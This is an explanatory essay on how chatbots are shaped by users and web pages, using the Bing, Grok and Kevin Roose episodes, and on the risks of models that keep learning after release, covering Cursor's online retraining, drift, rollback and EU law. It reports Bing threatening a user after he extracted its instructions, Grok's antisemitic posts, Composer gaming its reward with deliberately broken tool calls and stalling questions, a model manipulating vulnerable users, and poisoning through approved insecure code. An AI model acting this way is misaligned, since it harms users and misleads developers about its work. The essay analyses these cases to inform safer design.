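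### Pages that the model looks up

Search can spread one person's words much further than a conversation or a private note can, because the same page can turn up for anyone who asks about its subject. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, got Bing to reveal its hidden instructions and posted them on Twitter. Five days later, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*, he asked Bing what it knew about him. Bing searched the web, listed his personal details and called him a potential threat.

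Bing's accusation came from von Hagen's tweets, but his question may have contributed to the threat. In the version Willison reproduces, he asked Bing which mattered more to it, protecting its rules from him or not harming him. That wording invites a reply that treats him as an enemy. Bing answered that its rules were more important, and that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first".

Journalists had the same experience with their own articles. In a conversation with the Associated Press, Bing complained about past news coverage of its mistakes, denied having made them and compared the reporter to Hitler. According to its hidden instructions, the model's built-in knowledge ended sometime in 2021, so it must have learned of the coverage through search or from the reporter rather than in training.

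The five-turn limit was a poor remedy for this. The Associated Press found that Bing became defensive after a handful of questions about its mistakes, far fewer than the 15 Microsoft had mentioned. When the agency later asked for comment, Bing replied that it did not recall any such conversation. Clearing the context had removed the conversation, but Bing could still find articles about it, and each new report of its hostility added to the material it could find.

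Users can cause a chatbot to give false answers without any hostile intent. Willison (2023) traced one such error to a joke, posted on the forum Hacker News in March 2023, that Google had shut down its chatbot, Bard. A user then asked Bard when it would be shut down, and Bard replied that this had already happened, citing the joke. The user tweeted the reply, a news article discussed the tweet, and Bing cited the article as evidence that Bard was gone. The mistake passed from Bard to Bing without any retraining.

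An operator usually cannot delete somebody else's web page, but it can block the site, stop the model from searching on certain subjects, or add a warning to the system prompt. All three are much quicker than retraining, though somebody first has to notice which page is causing the problem.

### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X (formerly Twitter) when users tag it in a discussion. It first reads the posts in that discussion. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames.

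xAI blamed a change to the software around the model. In the company's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July accidentally brought back some old instructions. It was live for 16 hours, which means until about 3 pm the next day. xAI (2025) said that the update was independent of the language model itself, so the weights had not changed.

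To find the cause, xAI ran tests that included ablations, in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time and see whether the fault disappears. It identified three instructions:

- Grok should be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that" in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

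xAI said these instructions led Grok to give more weight to matching earlier posts in a discussion than to answering responsibly, so it reinforced hateful things users had already written there. Bing's hidden instructions had also required it to be "entertaining and engaging", and Willison suspected that this line explained some of its behaviour.

xAI's explanation is plausible, but it is probably incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend. The new version told it not to shy away from claims that were "politically incorrect". xAI's list of culprits does not include that line. An ablation could show that the three old instructions were necessary for the offensive posts without showing that they were sufficient, and xAI has not published the results. The company also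 had a reason to prefer an accident with old code to a deliberate change that its owner had been promoting.

The instructions don't explain where the model learned to write such things. Its training data included posts from X, and outside experts discussed whether that data had become more hateful as X relaxed its moderation. But Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* points out that a slow change in the data would not explain why the bot became so antisemitic after a single update. The most likely explanation is that the weights already made these replies possible, and the instructions and users' posts together made them much more likely.

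xAI removed the old code, and Grok returned to X without any retraining. But "MechaHitler" had become a meme by then. Musk launched a newer model, Grok 4, on 9 July, and when people asked it for its surname, it searched the web because it did not have one. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's admission that these searches picked up the joke about the earlier Grok. Replacing the model had not removed the name from the web, where the new one could read it.

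Grok 4 had a related fault. When someone asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject and aligned its answer with that, so a post by Musk could change what Grok told anyone who asked. xAI dealt with both faults by editing the system prompt to tell the model to reason independently and not to trust outside sources about its own identity. The second instruction covers only claims about Grok, so it wouldn't help a private person whom strangers had lied about online.

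### Was Grok another Tay?

Many people compared Grok with Tay. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, said in NYU Tandon's *Grok controversies raise questions about moderating, regulating AI content* that the technology was different but the problem was similar, because hate speech will appear unless developers deliberately guard against it. The comparison is fair but limited. Both bots praised Hitler on the same social network while hostile users egged them on, and both episodes happened to last about 16 hours. But the differences matter more for anyone trying to prevent a third case.

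| | Tay, 2016 | Grok, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How users influenced it | They dictated sentences, and may also have taught it some | It read their posts before replying |
| Who worded the offensive posts | Users, in many of the worst cases | The model |
| What failed, according to the company | An unnamed "vulnerability" | Old instructions that an update restored |
| Whether it kept users' words for later replies | Unknown | Not in its weights, but the posts stayed on X |
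| Repair | Microsoft withdrew the bot | xAI removed the instructions |

Grok's fault was harder to find in testing than Tay's echo command, because the same instructions could produce a harmless joke in a friendly discussion and a racist reply in a hateful one. Testers had to include the kind of discussion that trolls would start, since ordinary questions alone might not have revealed the problem.

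Grok also shows that frozen weights don't protect a chatbot from changes to its instructions. A company may test a model for weeks, but the results apply only to the model with the instructions it had at the time, and changing a few lines can undo them for every user at once. As Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek, "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people". In May 2025, less than two months before the July update, xAI had promised tighter review of such changes after someone altered Grok's prompt without permission and the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball.

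### When a published conversation becomes training data

A conversation can also affect other people more slowly, if somebody publishes it, other sites write about it, and a company later collects those pages to train a new model. The user's privacy settings don't prevent this, because the company takes the text from the public web and not from its own chat records.

The best-known possible example involves Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. In February 2023, Bing repeatedly told him it loved him, and his article about the conversation spread widely. For months afterwards, readers sent him screenshots of other chatbots that seemed hostile when his name came up. In an extract from his later account, published by Longreads, Roose describes a user asking a version of Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about him. It produced a long rant that ended, "I hate Kevin Roose." The model came out more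 than a year after the Bing conversation and had no connection with Microsoft.

Roose thought these models had learned to associate his name with the downfall of a famous chatbot. In The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, explained to him how this could happen. If a model memorises text from the internet, that text becomes part of the model.

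This evidence is suggestive but consists of only a handful of screenshots. Some of the chatbots may have searched for Roose's name and read the articles while answering, in which case the influence came from the context and not the weights. The question put to Llama 3, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?", was also leading. It implies a history between them, and a model with information about Bing could have been playing Bing's part. Even so, Llama 3 would have needed to get that information somewhere, and people can run it without web search, so training is the likelier source.

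Roose also improved what chatbots said about him. According to Simple Model's *Is AI Too Gullible to Trust?*, he used tricks such as placing white text, invisible to human readers, in pages the chatbots drew on. If the answers changed within days or weeks, the chatbots were almost certainly reading the pages as they answered, since new training data takes longer to have an effect. Researchers could test the slower route, through training data, by training two small models on the same text, leaving the articles about Bing and Roose out of one model's data, and asking both models about him with search turned off.

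Companies sometimes invite the public to contribute training data. In June 2025, Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training Grok. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. It isn't known whether xAI trained on any of them.

Text published on the web can enter several companies' models at once, and so reach all their users, because the companies all collect training data there. A company can filter out the offending pages before it trains the next version, but it cannot change copies of a model such as Llama 3 that people have already downloaded.

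## What does the record imply for assistants that keep learning after release?

No company appears to run a big general assistant whose weights change continuously as people talk to it. The closest widely used example in December 2026 is the code editor Cursor, whose maker has retrained two models within hours on programmers' reactions. Cursor's results suggest that a public product can learn quickly without failing as Tay did, at least when its users want working code and notice when they don't get it. An assistant that learned this fast from conversations about health, money or politics would be at greater risk, probably less from trolls than from being retrained several times a day on a slightly wrong reward.

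### Cursor's rapid retraining

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains the model on those reactions. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

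$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore earns more by showing nothing whenever the chance is below one in four.

This method needs fresh reactions because it updates a model using what users did with that same model's suggestions. Reactions to last month's version are much less useful. Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

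The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and ignored far fewer.

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described a training cycle of about five hours for Composer, Cursor's model for writing and editing code. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from people's work with the current version. It turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and runs automatic tests, including its own CursorBench. If the tests show no significant decline, it releases the new version.

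In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. It also doesn't compare them with the gains from slower training on the same data, so the test doesn't show how much the speed of training helped.

Composer falls between online learning and offline training. One programmer's reaction can affect the model for everyone else the same day, but only as a tiny part of a large batch, and only after the new version passes a release gate. The gate is automatic, however, and has to finish within a five-hour cycle.

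### When the reward taught the wrong lesson

Cursor's model, Composer, twice learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. Composer often has to use tools, for example to read a file. In one case, Cursor had been discarding training examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

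The second fault was harder to see. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, so a risky edit could lose points but a clarifying question could not. Composer began asking questions to put off risky edits. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward limited it, and the share of replies with edits fell. Jackson and colleagues say they noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

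The share of edits that users keep is a common measure of quality, but it can rise when a model stops attempting hard edits. Suppose a model makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which they keep half. Users keep 82 of the 100. If the model stops attempting the hard ones, the share rises to 90%, although the model now does less for them. Cursor's Tab model also learned to offer less, but Cursor wanted that, so a higher share alone doesn't show whether the developer would want the change.

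Cursor argues that real users make this kind of cheating easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will complain, while a simulated test would record a higher score. The argument is good for code, because broken code usually fails soon, but weaker for advice about a marriage or a business plan, where a flattering answer can please the person it misleads. The users who rated the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew mostly seemed to like it.

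### What the general assistants do

ChatGPT and Claude learn about individual users through memory, without changing their models' weights. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback.

Researchers use "continual learning" to mean learning from a sequence of experiences, whether this changes an assistant's weights or only the information it stores. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark with 120 sequences of workplace tasks, defines the term to include both. A product advertised as learning continually may therefore do nothing more than keep a file of notes.

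In a February 2026 post reproduced by the technology site KOCPC, Elon Musk wrote that Grok 4.2 "is able to learn rapidly" and would improve every week, with release notes. He did not say how it learns, but weekly versions with notes sound more like offline training on a fast schedule than a model that changes during conversations.

The leading laboratories treat continual learning as a goal they have yet to reach. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the problem might be easier than it looked. The Transcript Desk's *Why AI Progress Suddenly Feels Real* introduces an interview with OpenAI's Yann Dubois by calling continual learning one of AI's biggest unsolved problems. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026)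 reports that a transcript attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also describes it as a major unresolved challenge, but that DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript is genuine.

Researchers have built smaller systems whose weights do change during use. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a personal agent on its user's corrections, explicit feedback and repeated questions. According to Transformer, Google's Titans design keeps the main model frozen and attaches a small memory network that updates its own weights when something surprising happens.

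The 2026 benchmarks provide little evidence about whether such updates are safe or even useful, because they mostly test memory. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives AI systems sequences of related problems. In one, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and can save effort later by remembering how the tables work. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

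They measured learning by running each system both with and without its earlier experience. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivered:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves with experience. A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, gains 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost the most to run. With the same model, another memory system, Mem0, did about as well as plain context, so adding memory did not always reduce the gain.

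Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *SCLATE*, which tested ten combinations of agent software and memory. An added memory system did not reliably beat the one that came with the software. *AgentCL* also tests memory designs, using sequences of tasks designed so that earlier solutions can be reused. None of the systems that Asawa and colleagues tested changed its weights, which they list as a limitation. Their results show how much more today's assistants could learn from experience, but not that changing the weights would produce that learning.

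### The case for learning after release

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. Companies train models on tasks that a computer can repeat thousands of times and grade automatically. A model can't practice winning an election or building a business this way, so it has to learn such skills from scarce real experience. Real use also shows what people need and where the model fails, but most of that information never improves the model.

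Keeping a model frozen also harms users. Suppose an assistant misunderstands a new tax form and a thousand accountants correct it in the first week. If their corrections stay in private notes, everyone else gets the wrong answer until the next release. The company could add a warning about this form to the system prompt, but it couldn't do that for everything accountants know about their work.

Longer contexts may not be enough for an assistant to remember years of work. According to the podcast, Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, so a million tokens would take 320 gigabytes, more than twice what its weights take. Newer designs can compress this memory, and some form of compression will be necessary. One option is to put the main lessons into the weights.

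In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed argue that a model must keep updating because the world is far more complex than any model of it. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The two have founded a company to build systems that keep learning, so they have an interest in the claim and a chance to prove it.

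Some evidence on continual learning comes from manufacturing. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of Bosch's data on 25 product configurations to test ways of predicting when machines need maintenance. The models had to learn about new configurations without forgetting older ones still in production. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included some online methods. A factory is a favourable setting because its data doesn't come from users who may try to mislead the model, but the savings show what an organisation can lose when its models stop learning.

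### The case against

By testing a frozen model, a company can learn something about the model that people will use next month. Those results become less reliable once the weights change. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for models that learn after deployment, according to Transformer. Choi has since co-written the vision statement for *The Plural of Intelligence*, the website of Noeri, a start-up that sells companies AI that improves from its own use. The two positions are compatible only if Noeri can keep testing its customers' systems as they change.

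An assistant that keeps learning from its users could also learn to exploit them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert compares continual learning to social media feeds that adapt to each person, and warns of a rapid feedback loop with a company that has its own incentives. A company can already train a model to keep people talking, but a model that updated from each conversation could adjust to someone's weaknesses faster than anyone could review the change. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to give harmful encouragement only to the simulated users who would reward it.

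Assistants may not need weight updates to keep learning. If an assistant could keep six months of work in its context, it could learn a job while its weights stayed fixed and testable. This would be simpler than building safeguards for weight updates. In February 2026 Amodei doubted that continual learning was needed, and suggested that doing without it might be one way to keep AI safe.

The case for learning after release is strongest for narrow products like Tab, where users give the same kind of feedback millions of times and a bad suggestion wastes a second. It's weaker for general assistants, because their users want different things and may not find out for months that an answer was wrong. A related reason for patience, raised in the podcast, is that training weights takes so many examples that the successful online learners have each learned one thing from millions of people. This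 method is bad at learning the local knowledge that would make an assistant a better colleague.

### What carries over from Tay

Tay's users shared the "repeat after me" command within minutes of finding it. Developers of any assistant that learns from the public should expect users to share tricks for steering its training just as quickly. The danger grows when one person's success changes the assistant for everyone, because a group then has a reason to cooperate.

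Cursor's suggestions appear in private, unlike Tay's and Grok's posts, so a troll who approved bad code would get no public result. Someone who wanted to break into other people's software would have a stronger motive, so Cursor's lack of known incidents does not prove that its models could resist a serious attack.

When a bot learns from feedback, users can't supply the sentences it will repeat, but an attacker can still approve harmful replies. Hillel and colleagues showed this by planting code that skipped a security check.

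Today's models also recognise abuse much better than anything Microsoft had in 2016, so a company could have one read every conversation before training on it. Polite lies about obscure subjects would still be hard to catch, because the checking model may know no more about them than the model in training.

Accounts also help, because a company can trace and block a paying customer more easily than an anonymous visitor. But people can open many accounts or misuse someone else's.

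### Keeping a lesson to one user

The surest way to stop one person from corrupting another's assistant is to keep what each person teaches it separate. Notes are already kept this way. A company could also give each user a low-rank adapter, which is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. Transformer compares an adapter's size to that of a short phone video. At an assumed 100 megabytes each, adapters for 500 million people would fill 50 petabytes, which a large company could store. Testing 500 million slightly different assistants would be harder than storing the adapters.

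When lessons are kept separate, each user has to teach their assistant what others have already taught theirs. The separation also doesn't protect people from their own assistant, which could learn to flatter one lonely person without any other user seeing anything wrong.

Sharing lessons more widely can do harm even when they are true. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned skills from repairing code over 12 rounds. The researchers changed only where the agent could use the skills, keeping the proposed skills and the decisions about which to accept the same. This change determined whether a skill that helped with one kind of task improved or damaged the agent's overall performance. Checks on whether a lesson works should therefore also test which users it works for.

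Sharing what an assistant learns only within one organisation is a reasonable compromise. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and Noeri sells something similar. A careless employee could still mislead colleagues through the assistant, but a stranger could not, and the company would have a good chance of finding out who did it.

### Limits and delays

Limiting how much each account can contribute stops a few people from dominating the training data. High usage already gives some protection. Tab handles about 33 million requests in two hours, so 40 hostile accounts reacting 100 times each would supply only about one reaction in 8,000.

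That protection fails on rare subjects. If only 500 of those requests involved some little-used encryption library, the attackers' 4,000 reactions would make up 89% of the reactions to code that uses it. A limit of five per account would cut their share to 29% (200 of 700), assuming the honest reactions all came from different people. But the limit would also apply to the library's maintainer, who knows it best, and an attacker with 400 accounts could still submit 2,000 reactions.

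Delaying training on conversations protects against sudden attacks. If a company had to hold every conversation for a week before training on it, a one-day attack like the one on Tay would be over before it could affect the model's weights. The company would have time to notice the campaign, remove its conversations and honour requests for deletion. But the delay only helps if somebody reviews the conversations in that time, and a patient attacker can spread the same attack over months.

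Waiting has a less obvious drawback for systems like Composer. Jackson and colleagues say that training on an older version's data is harder and makes the model more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A week's delay could therefore worsen the reward problem even as it reduces the troll problem. For most conversations with a general assistant, the delay still seems worthwhile, since the company can use training methods that depend less on fresh data.

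Cursor expects some delay anyway, because users will give feedback less often as its agents take on longer tasks. That feedback should be a better basis for learning than a reaction to one edit, because it will cover a finished piece of work.

### Tests before each update, and slow drift

Automatic tests can stop an update with a known fault from reaching anyone. They take computing time at every cycle, and they have to catch a larger share of the harmful updates when a company updates more often. Suppose one proposed update in ten is harmful and the tests catch 99% of those. A company that releases five updates a year would let a harmful one through about once in 200 years. If it released one every five hours, or 1,752 a year, it would let through nearly two harmful ones a year. Small updates may do less damage, and the next may undo it, but the company has to be able to tell whether that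 has happened.

Tests also miss faults that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. A company can do that with a single, unchanging model, but if the weights had changed every five hours, OpenAI would also have had to work out whether each failure still existed.

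The most awkward case is a model that gets worse too slowly for any single update to fail its check. If the check compares each version with the one before and rejects any drop of more than 1% in an honesty score, a series of updates that each lower the score by 0.5% will all pass.

| Updates | Time, at five hours each | Drop from previous version | Drop from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 0.5% | 0.5% |
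| 11 | 2.3 days | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| 34 | 1 week | 0.5% | 15.7% |
| 144 | 30 days | 0.5% | 51.4% |

The model loses half its score in a month without failing a test. To catch this, the company should also compare each version with a fixed original. A rule that no version may score more than 5% below the original would block the eleventh update.

This comparison is also more reliable. If a model gets about 90% of 1,000 test questions right, chance alone moves its score by around one percentage point, so a single drop of 0.5 points is hard to distinguish from chance, while a drop of 5 points is easy to detect. The drawback is that a fixed reference can block deliberate improvements. If the developers decide that the assistant should refuse fewer medical questions, they have to choose a new reference, and a careless choice would include the accumulated drift in it.

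A fixed reference doesn't help with behaviour that no test measures. Composer's growing habit of asking questions is the best public example of a fault developing over successive versions, though Cursor does not say whether each version had passed its tests. Cursor caught it by watching how the model behaved in use. Developers of a general assistant could similarly track how often it agrees with people, declines tasks or encourages people to keep talking, even when nobody has complained.

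A company could also combine fast updates with slow tests. It could run quick checks every five hours while one version undergoes a two-day examination. To limit unexamined changes, it could restrict how much later versions differ from the last one that passed the examination, though this would give up some speed.

### Rollback

Rollback limits how long a bad update can do harm. Storage is cheap, so even a company that makes thousands of versions a year can keep them. The main drawback is that rollback also removes good changes that some users will have come to rely on.

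Rolling back to an earlier version works best after a sudden failure, such as the flattering GPT-4o update, when the company knows which version to restore. Slow drift may produce a long series of slightly worse versions, with no single bad one to undo. The company also has to correct the data or reward that caused the fault, because otherwise further training will reproduce it.

Restoring a model's old weights cannot retract what it has already produced. Insecure code it wrote may be running in someone's product, and text it helped write may be on the web, where other models can read it.

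### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows AI systems to keep learning after release. Its specific rules on such learning apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Everyday chatbots usually aren't in this class.

Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased output influences the data it later learns from. For example, a hiring system might rank men above equally good women. Recruiters mostly interview the people at the top of the list, and the system then learns from their hiring decisions. The system's provider must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take measures against any loop that remains. The article also requires protection against data poisoning, where appropriate.

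A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

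So the hiring system could retrain every week without a new assessment, if its provider had planned for this and set out how the system's performance might change. This is a sensible way to avoid certifying every update, but it depends heavily on the plan. A plan that limited only week-to-week changes would have the same weakness as the gate in the table. The Act separately requires providers to monitor high-risk systems in use, which could expose the drift.

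These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The models behind ChatGPT and similar assistants come under the EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI, which have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by simulating attacks, and reduce any serious risks they find. The Act does not specify how many times a model's weights may change before its provider must evaluate it again.
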